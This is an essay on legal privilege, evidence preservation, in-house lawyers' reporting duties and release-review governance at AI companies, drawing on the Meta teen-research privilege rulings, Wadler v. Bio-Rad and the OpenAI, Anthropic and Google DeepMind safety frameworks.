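Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia read the documents privately and ruled against Meta in October 2025. Her *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* describes their contents. In two, researchers relayed advice to remove parts of research showing that Meta knew about teenagers' developmental vulnerability, because government investigators could use them. The third concerned lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health. The fourth was about a presentation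 to executives on teenagers' exposure to harmful content. Meta already faced a related federal lawsuit when the researchers wrote these messages.

Williams found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed legal advice to obscure its liability. She added in a footnote that she was not deciding whether it had done so. Meta disagreed with the ruling and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. Curley (2026) reports in *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs* that Williams refused to reconsider in January 2026 and accused the company of "sleight of hand" in recharacterizing the messages.

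Two California courts looked at the same four documents that month and kept them privileged. The federal court explained its reasons at length, and *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026) goes through them document by document. The court agreed that advice to destroy or irreversibly alter evidence would lose the privilege. But it found that Meta never made the changes discussed in the first two documents, which concerned a study proposal. Lawyers' edits did go into the slide deck for executives, but Meta still had the earlier versions. The court ordered Meta to produce the versions from before and after the advice so the plaintiffs could compare them.

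The District's Court of Appeals let Williams's orders stand in July, but this was a weak endorsement. According to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026), the judges would have intervened only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" the conclusion that Meta had used legal advice to further a fraud. Because the District has joined the August settlement, a court may never decide whether Meta did so.

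The federal court's approach seems better for documents that exist. If both versions survive, a jury can see what the lawyers changed without reading their advice. The approach works badly for research that never happened, because a study a lawyer stopped at the planning stage has no results to compare. The other California court, in Los Angeles, held that advice about how to direct future research is privileged as long as nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation. Plaintiffs there can point out that a company chose not to study a danger, but they can't see the legal advice behind the choice.

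Jason Sattizahn, a former Meta researcher, has made a related allegation about the company's virtual reality products, and state plaintiffs planned to call him to testify that in-house lawyers pushed him to change his findings. Meta objected that those conversations were privileged legal advice. In August 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who was hearing the states' federal case, refused to bar the testimony outright, though she doubted that research on virtual reality was relevant to a case about social media. Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026) quotes her view that a lawyer's comments on ongoing research are "business advice" and so not privileged. She also said that even if the advice to change a report were privileged, the researcher could generally describe what the original report contained.

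So a lawyer's comment on a study may be privileged in a state court in Los Angeles but available to the plaintiffs in a federal court in Oakland. AI companies in California can be sued in both, so their safety staff would be wise to assume that a jury may read whatever a lawyer tells them about a draft.

### Commissioning, sending and keeping the record

A company begins to affect whether a safety record is privileged when it orders the work. If the safety team runs a test because every release needs one, the results are ordinary business records. If the general counsel orders an inquiry after an accident to find out whether the company broke the law, the lawyers' interviews and analysis have a good claim to privilege. Putting a lawyer nominally in charge of routine testing probably does little to make the results privileged, because federal courts in California look at the primary purpose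 of a communication, and the primary purpose of a release test is to decide whether to release a model.

Too much legal direction can also hurt the company. Suppose an AI agent damages a customer's network, and the company wants to show that it had tested for this carefully. If it has treated the testing as privileged, disclosing only the helpful parts to gain an advantage in a lawsuit may force it to hand over the rest of the privileged material on that subject. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, advises companies that run autonomous systems to document their risk controls, since jurors may treat an AI system's unexpected conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards. A company that keeps all its documentation secret would find it hard to follow that advice.

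It is usually better to put technical findings and legal questions in separate documents. The safety team owns the technical record, which contains the test method, results, model version, uncertainty and recommendation. Staff send questions about what the law requires to a lawyer in a message that refers to the technical record without repeating it. Engineers can then read the results freely, and the lawyer can reply bluntly.

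The technical record needs to reach whoever can fix the problem and whoever can hold the release. A lawyer should often see it too, partly because a lawyer who learns of serious lawbreaking may have a professional duty to report it to more senior people. The legal advice should go to far fewer people. Forwarding it outside the company, for example to an assessor of the kind OpenAI now hosts, could waive the privilege. Sending the assessor an ordinary technical record doesn't carry that risk.

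A company must preserve relevant documents once a lawsuit is reasonably foreseeable, which may be months before anyone files one. The instruction to preserve them is called a legal hold. At an AI company, it may cover chat messages, drafts, test transcripts and system logs, and perhaps the model itself, since nobody can rerun a test on a deleted model.

Staff under a legal hold can still correct mistakes, but they should save a new dated version and leave the old one unchanged. Automatic deletion has to stop for the relevant accounts. Berman notes that the federal rule allows sanctions when a party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic information and nobody can restore or replace it. Meta's old drafts therefore helped it a great deal. The federal court said a basic premise of its ruling will be gone if those drafts turn out not to exist.

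### One finding, written badly and well

Take the invented chatbot from the previous section, which gave attack advice in 6 of 40 tests shortly before a Friday update. A frightened tester might write this to the whole team:

> PRIVILEGED!!! The new update is a terrorism coach. We are being grossly negligent and everyone here knows it. If this ships on Friday people will die. Copying Legal so it can't get out. Please delete after reading.

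The tester may well be right to be frightened, but an executive can't do much with this message because it contains no test results and no request for a specific decision. "Grossly negligent" is a legal conclusion that the tester isn't qualified to draw, and "everyone here knows it" is a guess about other people that a plaintiff's lawyer would want to quote in court. The label at the top doesn't make the message privileged. The request to delete it is the worst part, because it looks like an attempt to destroy evidence and may be one if a lawsuit is already foreseeable.

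A better version starts with a technical record, which goes to the head of the product and the head of the safety team:

> The chatbot gave usable attack advice in 6 of 40 adversarial tests of Friday's update (15%; the true rate could plausibly be 6% to 30%). I have attached the transcripts and the model version. Several people could die if a user followed the advice. We wrote the test conversations ourselves, so we don't know how often real users would get this result. I recommend holding the update until the rate is below 1 in 200. Please reply by noon on Thursday.

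A separate message goes to the product lawyer:

> I am asking for legal advice about Friday's update. Would releasing it at the failure rate shown in the safety team's test record violate any law or our published safety framework?

The better version still mentions deaths. If management ignored it, it would probably hurt the company more in court than the angry one, because it gives a failure rate with transcripts attached, which a defense lawyer can't dismiss as an outburst. But it also gives the company a good chance to avoid the harm.

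Legal review can also make a finding too bland to use. A cautious editor might reduce it to "testing identified opportunities to strengthen responses in certain sensitive scenarios". That sentence is hard to attack in court, but an executive who read it would see no reason to delay the launch.

### The case for legal control

The fullest recent defense of legal review comes from an interested party. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, filed the *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) in support of Meta, jointly with the internet trade association NetChoice. The brief argues that lawyers make documents more accurate by catching drafts that present one employee's speculation as the company's conclusion or use a legal term such as "negligence" loosely.

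This is true of some edits and false of others, as four possible changes to the chatbot finding show.

| Tester's draft | Lawyer's edit | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "People will die" | "Several people could die if a user followed the advice" | More accurate |
| "This is negligence" | "The failure rate is above our limit of 1 in 200" | Replaces a legal opinion with a fact |
| "6 of 40 tests" | "Some tests" | Removes the fact that the decision depends on |
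| "Hold the update" | "Monitor after launch" | Replaces the tester's recommendation with a different one |

An edit that could change the reader's decision needs to be based on evidence. Removing a true statement because an investigator might use it can't be justified on grounds of accuracy, but that is roughly what Williams said Meta's researchers were advised to do. A lawyer who disagrees with a recommendation can write a separate one so that the executive can read both.

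The Chamber also argues that companies need confidentiality to ask lawyers frank questions. Without it, they may avoid lawyers or censor themselves. That is a good argument, and Williams accepted the general point. Her order quotes an old remark that half of a decent lawyer's practice is "telling would-be clients that they are damned fools and should stop". An executive is more likely to ask for that kind of advice, and to hear it, if it stays private. This is a reason to keep the advice secret, but it doesn't follow that lawyers should decide what a researcher may record.

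There is also some tension in the Chamber's position. It warns that a weak privilege would lead companies to self-censor, but its examples of ordinary legal guidance include a manual's advice to tell employees to "stop writing memos or correspondence regarding the dispute". That may be sensible in a lawsuit over one broken contract, but when the dispute is about whether a product is hurting people now, someone has to keep writing about the problem.

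Safety findings often contain real users' conversations, some of them about illness, abuse or suicide, and a lawyer is right to protect those users' privacy by limiting who can read the transcripts. The company can usually do this by removing names and restricting the attachments, while leaving the failure rate and the recommendation available to everyone who needs them.

A senior data analyst at Meta told a Tennessee jury that the company shouldn't publish its user research, because an earlier leak had shown him how it could be "misinterpreted and misrepresented", according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*. Outsiders do sometimes misread internal research, but this argument against publishing it gives no reason to keep a finding from the company's own executives.

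### Whether fear of lawsuits stops AI staff from writing

Several articles warn that internal discussion and research about safety can create legal risk for a company. Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Cases Rewrite Playbook, Sidestep Free Speech Shield* tells in-house lawyers that every internal debate over engagement features is now potential evidence, and argues that AI products will probably lack the "neutral host" defense that social media companies have used. After Meta's losses in March 2026, a CNBC story quoted by Currier (2026), in *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety*, observed that researchers' work can become a liability for the company that hired them. The National CIO Review's *Meta's Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure* concludes that companies may become less willing to study harm to users.

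These are predictions, mostly by people following the social media trials. They aren't backed by counts of warnings at an AI company before and after a lawsuit, or by accounts from AI staff who avoided recording a risk because they feared it would come up in court. The Meta documents are better evidence that lawyers at one technology company tried to shape research because of litigation, but they concern social media and date from 2022 and 2023.

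However, OpenAI published its estimate of how many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning, a figure that any plaintiff's lawyer could use. A company ruled by fear of litigation would presumably have withheld it, although one publication is little evidence of what staff write privately.

The effect is probably real, but it varies with the type of risk. A large developer that stopped recording the risks California requires it to assess would create a new legal problem for itself. But the list of those risks in Kodama and Chen's guide doesn't include emotional dependence on a chatbot or the worsening of a user's delusions. A nervous company can more easily decide not to study harms like these.

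## What an in-house lawyer must do and may do

If a lawyer reads the tester's memo about the dangerous chatbot, and the release would break the law and seriously damage the company, the lawyer must take the matter higher, as far as the board if necessary. The tester has no such duty, and the lawyer's mostly disappears if the release is dangerous but legal. The lawyer also has much less freedom than the tester to tell anyone outside the company.

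### The company is the client

Under the American Bar Association's *Rule 1.13* (2023), a model that states adapt for their own lawyers, an in-house lawyer represents the organization, which acts through the people authorized to run it. The chief executive is not her client, even though he may hire her, set her pay and fire her, and neither are the product's users or the public.

An in-house lawyer's client is the company, but she takes her instructions from executives and can easily mistake them for the client. Simon (2016), in *Duties to Organizational Clients*, calls this mistake the "Managerialist Fallacy". It matters when an executive's interests conflict with the company's, for example when a vice president's bonus depends on a December launch that could leave the company with years of lawsuits.

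Safety staff can make a similar mistake by treating a company lawyer as their own. When a researcher tells the lawyer about a plan to call a regulator, the lawyer still represents the company. If the company's interests conflict with the researcher's, the lawyer has to explain whom she represents. A researcher who hears that explanation should probably stop talking and find their own lawyer.

According to the official comments in the State Bar of California's *California Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026), lawyers must ordinarily accept a company's business decisions, "including ones entailing serious risk".

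### Reporting up under the model rules

Model Rule 1.13 requires a lawyer to act when she knows that someone in the company is breaching, or plans to breach, a duty owed to the company or a law for which the company could be held responsible. The rule applies only if the matter is related to her work and the violation is likely to harm the company substantially. She must then normally refer the matter to a higher authority within the company, and in a serious enough case to the board.

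The duty applies only if the company itself is likely to be injured. A release that will probably kill ten strangers triggers it only if the release also breaks the law and is likely to hurt the company.

If the board won't deal with a clear violation, and the lawyer reasonably believes that substantial injury to the company is reasonably certain, she may disclose information outside the company, but only what is necessary to prevent that injury. A lawyer whom the company hired to investigate the alleged violation or defend against it doesn't have this permission. That excludes the lawyer running the inquiry into an AI accident, who may know the most about it.

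Model Rule 1.6, on confidentiality, has a separate exception that lets a lawyer reveal client information to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm. The exception applies even if nobody is breaking the law, but it never requires her to disclose anything.

### California's stricter rules

Many AI company lawyers work in California, and those with a license from another state generally have to register there and follow its rules.

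California's version of Rule 1.13 took effect in November 2018. Before that, a lawyer could report up if there was either a violation or a likely substantial injury to the company. Now she must report up, but only if both are present, as the Bar Association of San Francisco's *New Reporting Up Requirements for Attorneys Representing Organizations* explains. The duty applies only if she knows about the conduct, but she doesn't have to realize that it is illegal or harmful to the company if she reasonably should.

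The model rule lets an in-house lawyer disclose information outside the company when the board refuses to act, but California has no equivalent. There, she can keep arguing or resign. To save lives, she may break confidentiality only to prevent a criminal act that she reasonably believes is likely to kill or seriously injure someone.

Suppose a medical chatbot is about to go on sale, and a lawyer is convinced its dosage errors will kill patients. If selling it isn't a crime, the model rule may still let her warn a regulator, but California's rule doesn't.

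The exception applies even when the criminal isn't the client. In the Tumbler Ridge case, a California lawyer at OpenAI who reasonably believed that disclosure was necessary to prevent a shooting might have had permission to call the police herself. She would first have had to try to persuade the company to act, if that was reasonable, and to consider the laws on user privacy. Unlike OpenAI's referral policy, the exception doesn't depend on timing, since under the comments imminence "is not a prerequisite to disclosure". The exception is much harder to apply to a model that might one day help an unknown attacker.

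### Part 205 and Anthropic's filing

Lawyers at companies with public securities have further duties under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC)'s *Standards of Professional Conduct for Attorneys* (2003), usually called Part 205. The SEC regulates American securities markets.

These rules apply to lawyers who deal with the SEC on the company's behalf or give securities-law advice on documents that will go to it. Such a lawyer must report credible evidence that a material violation is reasonably likely, even if she doesn't know that one has happened. Material violations are violations of securities law, serious breaches of the duties that directors and officers owe the company, and "similar" violations of other laws.

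The lawyer first tells the chief legal officer, or both the chief legal officer and the chief executive. The chief legal officer has to look into the concern and report back to her. If she doesn't get an appropriate response within a reasonable time, she must go to the board's audit committee, to another committee of outside directors if there is no audit committee, or to the full board. She may skip the executives if telling them would be futile. A junior lawyer can meet the duty by telling her supervisor, and may go further if she reasonably believes the supervisor has failed to comply.

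A company can also set up a special board committee to receive these reports. A lawyer who reports to that committee has met her duty and doesn't need to judge the response. This makes her job easier, but it also means that nobody outside the committee has to check whether anyone acted on the report.

A company comes under Part 205 as soon as it files a registration statement to sell shares, even before the statement takes effect. Anthropic filed its statement on October 26, 2026. The draft it submitted in June probably didn't count, since Anthropic (2026) described it as a confidential submission. Since October, the rules have applied to any Anthropic lawyer who gives securities-law advice on the filing, including a safety lawyer who gives such advice on the passages about model testing. They still don't cover a product lawyer who never works on SEC documents.

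The filing also gives lawyers more statements to get right. In it, Anthropic warns investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the filing still plays down the danger. Vague understatement is hard to attack in court, but a specific warning can mislead if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. The federal appeals court for California accepted that argument in 2021, in a case about a privacy flaw that Google's parent company had not disclosed. So if a company tells investors that its safeguards might fail, and a lawyer working on the filing learns that they have already failed in a way investors would care about, she probably has something to report.

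Part 205 also allows a lawyer to disclose confidential information to the SEC without the company's consent, mainly to prevent or repair substantial financial injury to the company or its investors. She could therefore warn the SEC about a fraud that will cause shareholders large losses, but not about a danger to the public if shareholders won't lose money from it.

| Rules | When the lawyer must report inside the company | When she may disclose outside |
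|---|---|---|
| ABA model rules | She knows of conduct that is a violation and likely to injure the company substantially | The board won't deal with a clear violation that is reasonably certain to injure the company; or to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury |
| California | The same two conditions, including consequences she should have recognized | To prevent a criminal act likely to cause death or serious injury |
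| Part 205 | She has credible evidence of a material violation | To the SEC, to prevent or repair serious financial injury, or to prevent perjury or fraud on the SEC |

### The duty of oversight, and lawful dangers

Directors have a legal reason of their own to want these reports. Anthropic, like most large American companies, is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware's courts hold directors to a duty of oversight, which comes from the 1996 *Caremark* decision. Directors breach it if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting problems to them, or if they have one and consciously ignore its warnings. Shareholders who sue on this ground usually lose, because they have to show bad faith and not just carelessness.

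Shareholders got further in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a suit brought after contaminated Blue Bell ice cream killed three people. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit go ahead because the complaint alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. Directors of an AI company who never ask about model testing would risk a similar suit.

In January 2023, Delaware judge Travis Laster ruled that corporate officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight, though only within their own areas. Shareholders had sued over sexual harassment at McDonald's and accused its former head of human resources of ignoring warning signs. A general counsel's area includes legal compliance, so one who deliberately hides a report that a launch would be illegal could be personally liable.

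These rules don't help much when a danger is lawful. Delaware's courts treat a failure to oversee legal compliance differently from a bad business risk, and in 2009 they dismissed oversight claims against Citigroup's directors over losses on subprime mortgages. If a chatbot deepens some users' delusions and no law forbids it, Rule 1.13 doesn't require the lawyer to report the problem. Part 205 probably doesn't either, unless the company has misled investors. Directors who ignore the problem are unlikely to lose a lawsuit over oversight.

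She can still go to the board, because California lets a lawyer refer upward any matter she reasonably believes is important enough to the company. But she isn't required to, and a general counsel who dislikes the idea can call it overstepping.

SB 53 closes part of this gap. It makes a large developer's safety framework binding, so the lawyer may now have to report a broken promise that she previously only had permission to report. That duty ends if the company removes the promise from its framework.

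Anthropic's legal form also helps a little. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated mission and the interests of people its conduct affects. They can hold back a lawful but dangerous model even if shareholders lose money. But if they release it, the people it harms can't sue them for getting the balance wrong.

### Meta's chatbot content rules

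Lawyers can also approve dangerous policies. In August 2025, Reuters published details of Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*. The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Reuters reported that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved them.

Meta confirmed the document was real. A spokesman, Andy Stone, said the examples were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that the company had removed them. He said Meta should never have allowed such conversations with children, and admitted that its enforcement had been inconsistent.

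Stone's explanation is hard to reconcile with the approvals, because several departments had a chance to catch one writer's error. The public record doesn't show what Meta's lawyers thought they were approving. They may have read only parts of the document, or checked only whether it was legal. Few laws in 2025 dealt with chatbots flirting with minors, so a lawyer who checked only legality could have approved it.

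People in the company can then take "Legal approved it" to mean "this is safe". OpenAI has also had a dispute over what its lawyers had cleared. A lawyer can make this misreading less likely by writing down which question she answered, for example: "I reviewed these rules for compliance with US law. I have not assessed whether they are safe for children, and I think someone should before launch." The model rules expressly allow lawyers to raise moral and social considerations in their advice, so she may also say that she finds the company's rule appalling.

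### A release that will breach the safety framework

In an invented case, a large California developer's published framework promises that outside experts will test the safeguards on any model with dangerous hacking skills before release. On Monday, a product lawyer sees that the launch is set for Friday, two weeks before the outside test will end. The vice president in charge tells her that the company will finish the test after launch and that nobody reads that paragraph of the framework anyway.

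Breaking the promise would violate SB 53, so the first condition for mandatory reporting is met. The condition about substantial injury is less certain. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation would barely affect a rich company. For Anthropic, which has about $131 billion on hand by Mowshowitz's count, it would be less than a thousandth of 1% of that money. The lawyer therefore has to consider other harm to the company, such as lawsuits after an attack, lost customers or claims by investors, which together could easily be substantial. If she isn't sure, she is still allowed to report up.

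She would do best to take the steps in this order:

1. On Monday, she reads the framework closely and checks the dates with the safety team. The framework may contain an exception, or the model may fall below the threshold.
2. The same day, she writes to the vice president that a Friday launch would breach the framework and SB 53. She suggests a two-week delay and asks for an answer by Tuesday noon. California's comments allow her to start here if he has simply misunderstood the law.
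3. If he insists, she goes to the general counsel on Tuesday with the same facts and his reply. A junior lawyer may generally rely on her supervisor's reasonable answer to an arguable question, but "nobody reads that paragraph" isn't one.
4. The general counsel takes it to the chief executive, and to the board or its safety committee if the chief executive won't move. If Part 205 applies, the audit committee may have to hear of it too. This has to happen by Thursday, since a board that learns of the breach on Saturday can't prevent it.
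5. If the board decides to launch anyway, the lawyer keeps advising against it and refuses to help. California forbids lawyers to assist in conduct they know is illegal, so she can't draft a statement that the company followed its framework.
6. She may resign, and must if staying would make her break the professional rules. If she resigns over this, or believes the company fired her for reporting it, she has to take the steps she reasonably thinks necessary to make sure the board knows.

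At step 2, the company may be able to avoid a violation by changing its framework. SB 53 allows this as long as the company publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. If the company deletes the promise on Wednesday, the Friday launch may be legal even though the safeguards are still untested. The lawyer should then tell the board that the danger hasn't changed and that the published explanation must be true, even if the real reason is the launch date and the company would rather not disclose it.

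Whatever the board decides, an in-house lawyer can't take her concern to the state attorney general, a reporter, an outside assessor or a friend at another AI company unless the company consents or one of the narrow exceptions applies. She can still urge the company to report itself. Her duty of confidentiality continues after she leaves the company, and she can lose her license for breaching it. A California appeals court held in *Fox Searchlight v. Paladino* (2001) that a fired in-house lawyer may tell her own lawyers what they need to know to bring a wrongful termination claim.

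### A general counsel who lost his job

Sanford Wadler, while general counsel of the laboratory equipment company Bio-Rad, came to suspect that its staff in China were paying bribes. Bennett (2019), in *Wadler v. Bio-Rad Laboratories*, recounts the evidence in the light most favorable to Wadler, as an appeals judge must after a jury has sided with him.

Wadler testified that he told the chief executive, Norman Schwartz, about possible bribery and that Schwartz said he wouldn't do anything about it. In February 2013, Wadler bypassed him and sent a memo to the board's audit committee. It listed free products added to shipments, missing sales records and contracts without anti-bribery terms. Two days after Schwartz heard about the memo, he told the head of human resources that Wadler had "been acting a little bizarre lately". An outside law firm investigated and reported on June 4 that it had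 found no evidence of bribery in China. Schwartz fired Wadler three days later.

Bio-Rad said it had dismissed Wadler for poor performance and bad relations with management. The jury didn't believe it, and the award came to $10.92 million plus interest. In 2019 the appeals court removed $2.96 million of that, because the Dodd-Frank Act, which had doubled his award for lost earnings, doesn't protect people who report only inside their company. The court also threw out the verdict under the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act, because the trial judge had misdescribed the law to the jury, and left open the possibility of a new trial on that claim. But it upheld the verdict under California law, which left Wadler with about $7.96 million.

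Wadler only had to show that he had reasonable grounds to suspect bribery in China, not that anyone had paid a bribe. That standard helps lawyers at AI companies, who will often have to report before anyone knows how a model will behave. But the Dodd-Frank ruling means that the act doesn't protect a lawyer who follows the professional rules and reports only to the board.

Wadler also needed to show the jury confidential documents. California allows a fired in-house lawyer to sue, but only if she can prove her case without breaching attorney-client privilege. Bio-Rad argued that this ruled out most of his evidence. In *Wadler v. Bio-Rad Laboratories, Inc. et al*, the Northern District of California disagreed. Because his federal and state claims overlapped, the court applied federal privilege law, which let him use what he reasonably needed. The court also held that Sarbanes-Oxley overrides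 California's ethics rules, according to Presnell on Privileges' *Despite Privilege, GC May Pursue Whistleblower Retaliation Suit under SOX and Dodd–Frank* (2017).

A lawyer at a privately held AI company may have no federal claim, and California's limit could then defeat her case. Sarbanes-Oxley protects staff of companies that have registered securities or must file regular reports with the SEC. A company that has filed to go public generally meets neither condition until its filing takes effect. Its lawyers may therefore have the reporting duties of Part 205 for weeks or months before they have the protection that helped Wadler.

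### Whether SB 53 protects lawyers

SB 53 protects employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and it doesn't exclude lawyers. Anthropic has advertised for a safety lawyer to be the first legal contact for strange AI behavior. A lawyer in that job would have a good argument that the law protects them, but one who negotiates office leases would not.

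A protected employee may report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to someone with authority over her or to a colleague with the power to investigate. A lawyer can make such a report without breaching confidentiality, so the law probably protects her when she does.

SB 53 also protects reports to the state attorney general and federal authorities, but it doesn't expressly release lawyers from their duty of confidentiality. California's general whistleblower law lets employers act against staff who violate attorney-client privilege. Until a court rules on the question, a lawyer who reports client secrets to the attorney general under SB 53 risks her license.

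### Studies of general counsels as gatekeepers

The best evidence on whether company lawyers prevent wrongdoing comes from listed companies in other industries. In *Executive Lawyers*, Morse, Wang and Wu (2016) compared companies that hired a lawyer into the top executive team with companies that didn't, before and after the hire. Hiring a lawyer was associated with 50% fewer compliance breaches and 32% fewer monitoring breaches. The reductions were smaller where the lawyer's pay gave stronger incentives to work on business strategy, as pay in company shares tends to do.

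These figures probably overstate what the lawyers achieved. A company that promotes its lawyer may also be taking other steps to improve its conduct, and comparing it with other companies only partly corrects for this.

Jagolinzer, Larcker and Taylor (2011) found that executives who needed the general counsel's approval before trading their own company's shares made substantially smaller profits from those trades, which suggests that they were using less inside information. Hopkins, Maydew and Venkatachalam (2015) found that companies with highly paid general counsels had more aggressive accounting, although those lawyers seemed to keep it from becoming an outright violation.

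The finding about approvals probably transfers best to AI companies. A lawyer who must sign off before the company can act has more influence than one who only advises, and a company can give a lawyer or a safety officer that power over releases. But lawyers understand insider trading, and its rules are fairly clear. A lawyer can't judge a model's hacking skills without the safety team, so her approval is worth little unless she has to see their findings first.

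The accounting result suggests that well-paid lawyers may tolerate whatever stays just inside the law. If so, they will stop fewer dangerous practices in AI, because the law forbids less there. None of these studies measured physical harm, so the 50% figure can't be used to estimate how many dangerous releases a good general counsel would prevent.

Pay in shares is a bigger problem at an AI company about to go public. If a lawyer holds $5 million in stock and disclosing a safety failure would cut the share price by 10%, honestly advising the company to disclose it could cost her $500,000. The State Bar of California's *Formal Opinion Interim No. 21-0003* (2025), a draft ethics opinion, treats ordinary stock options as no great threat to a lawyer's judgment when she joins. But if her holdings create a significant risk of skewing her advice on a particular matter, she may need the company's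 written consent to keep advising on it. If she can't advise competently even with that consent, she has to pass the matter to a lawyer without the conflict. The State Bar put the draft out for another round of comments, open until May 2026, as *Proposed Formal Opinion Interim No. 21-0003 (Ethics of In-House Counsel)* (2026).

If a company pays all its lawyers partly in shares, everyone in the legal department may have a conflict of interest. The board would then do better to ask an outside law firm, paid in cash, whether a safety failure has to be disclosed in the filing.

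## Bringing a safety concern to the release decision

A tester's finding or a lawyer's objection can delay a model only if it reaches the release review, the internal process for deciding whether to launch. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published some rules for this process. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive makes or shares in the final decision, so staff who want to delay a launch usually have to persuade him or get the board to intervene.

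### OpenAI

Under version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, staff run automated tests on every covered model before launch and put the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group reads the report and decides whether the model has crossed a danger threshold. If there isn't enough evidence to decide, the group can ask for slower work, such as expert red teaming or laboratory studies.

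When a model has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways severe harm could happen, the safeguards against each, how well they work and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend the launch or stronger safeguards, or ask for more evidence.

The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision. He may accept a risk that the group considers too high, or decide without the group, which under the framework "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Management appoints the group's members for one-year terms, so it might not reappoint a member who often recommends delay. Management also picks the chair, who has the final say within the group.

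The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports from management, and the board can reverse a decision. A launch therefore goes ahead unless the directors intervene, which they can do only if they hear about the problem in time.

OpenAI promises to document the reports the advisory group receives and the group's reasoning. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation. The Preparedness Framework doesn't specifically require the chief executive to record why he rejected a recommendation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its May 2026 document on SB 53 and the European rules, partly fills this gap. It commits the company to explaining in writing why a model's risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that judgment. OpenAI also treats this document as its safety framework under SB 53, so launching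 a covered model without a written justification could break the law as well as company policy.

Many serious concerns never enter this process. The Preparedness Framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Frontier Governance Framework has a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The hypothetical chatbot that gave attack advice in 6 of 40 tests could contribute to several deaths, so it would probably fall below both thresholds. Its tester would have to use the product's ordinary launch review, and would need to know who runs that review.

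### Anthropic

Anthropic builds its process around Risk Reports, published every three to six months, rather than individual launches. Under version 3.4 of its policy, in force since July 2026, internal experts draft the report, colleagues look for weaknesses in it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. Anthropic must also publish an analysis when it launches a much more capable model. If it determines that a model in internal use is significantly riskier than those it has already analyzed, it has 30 days to publish one. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also covers a review before internal deployment.

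The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the internal feedback along with each approved report, so a researcher who puts an objection into the feedback can expect it to reach the directors even if the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer think it is wrong. At least 200 employees also receive the unredacted report, and some of them would probably notice if it left out a serious objection.

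The policy doesn't spell out how the board or the Trust would reverse a decision, though the board can overrule a chief executive anyway. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and veto the reviewers chosen, according to Anthropic's change log (2026). But Anthropic may take a week after the board gets the report to send it to the reviewers, who then have 30 days to comment. Their criticism could arrive more than five weeks after the directors first saw the report, too late to affect a launch the following Friday.

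### Google DeepMind

At Google DeepMind, the Launch Review forum approves model releases, according to Google (2026). Other forums review the applications built on those models. Google also has an AGI Futures Council of senior managers and board members of its parent company, Alphabet. Google says the council complements the launch reviews, which is a vaguer role than hearing appeals against their decisions.

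Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, took effect in April. For models with critical capabilities, staff must prepare a safety case, a written argument that they have reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. According to the policy tracker ConductAtlas, an "appropriate corporate governance body" must approve the safety case before general release. One newsletter analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the new governance section thin and criticizes its reliance on internal judgment. That seems fair, since an employee with an objection can't tell from the word "appropriate" where to send it.

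| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts who draft the Risk Report | Staff who prepare the safety case |
| Who decides | Chief executive or delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes also the board and the Trust | Launch Review forum; a governance body approves the safety case |
| Who can reverse it | The board | The board, under its general authority | Not clearly specified |
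| What must be in writing | Test and safeguard reports, the group's reasoning, the justification for accepting the risk | Risk Report, including why the benefits justify the risks | Safety case for models with critical capabilities |

### The disputed legal clearance at OpenAI

All of these rules assume that the model enters the review. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, described a model that nearly didn't.

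In May 2026, the court saw a video of Murati's testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, in which Elon Musk accused Sam Altman and OpenAI of betraying the company's nonprofit mission. Murati said Altman had told her that the legal department had decided a new GPT model didn't need to go through the deployment safety board, the internal group that reviewed models before release. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, she said "No," according to Techyes (2026).

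Murati checked with Jason Kwon, then the general counsel. His account didn't match Altman's, and she made sure the model went through the safety board anyway, AI Directory reports.

Murati's testimony was sworn, and Futurism's *Under Oath* points out that she risked a perjury charge if she lied. It is strong evidence that the clearance didn't exist, but weaker evidence that Altman knew it didn't. A lawyer might have told him that no law required a review, and he might have taken this to mean the model didn't need one. Murati called her criticism of Altman "completely management related" and said she had wanted him to lead with clarity and stop undermining her.

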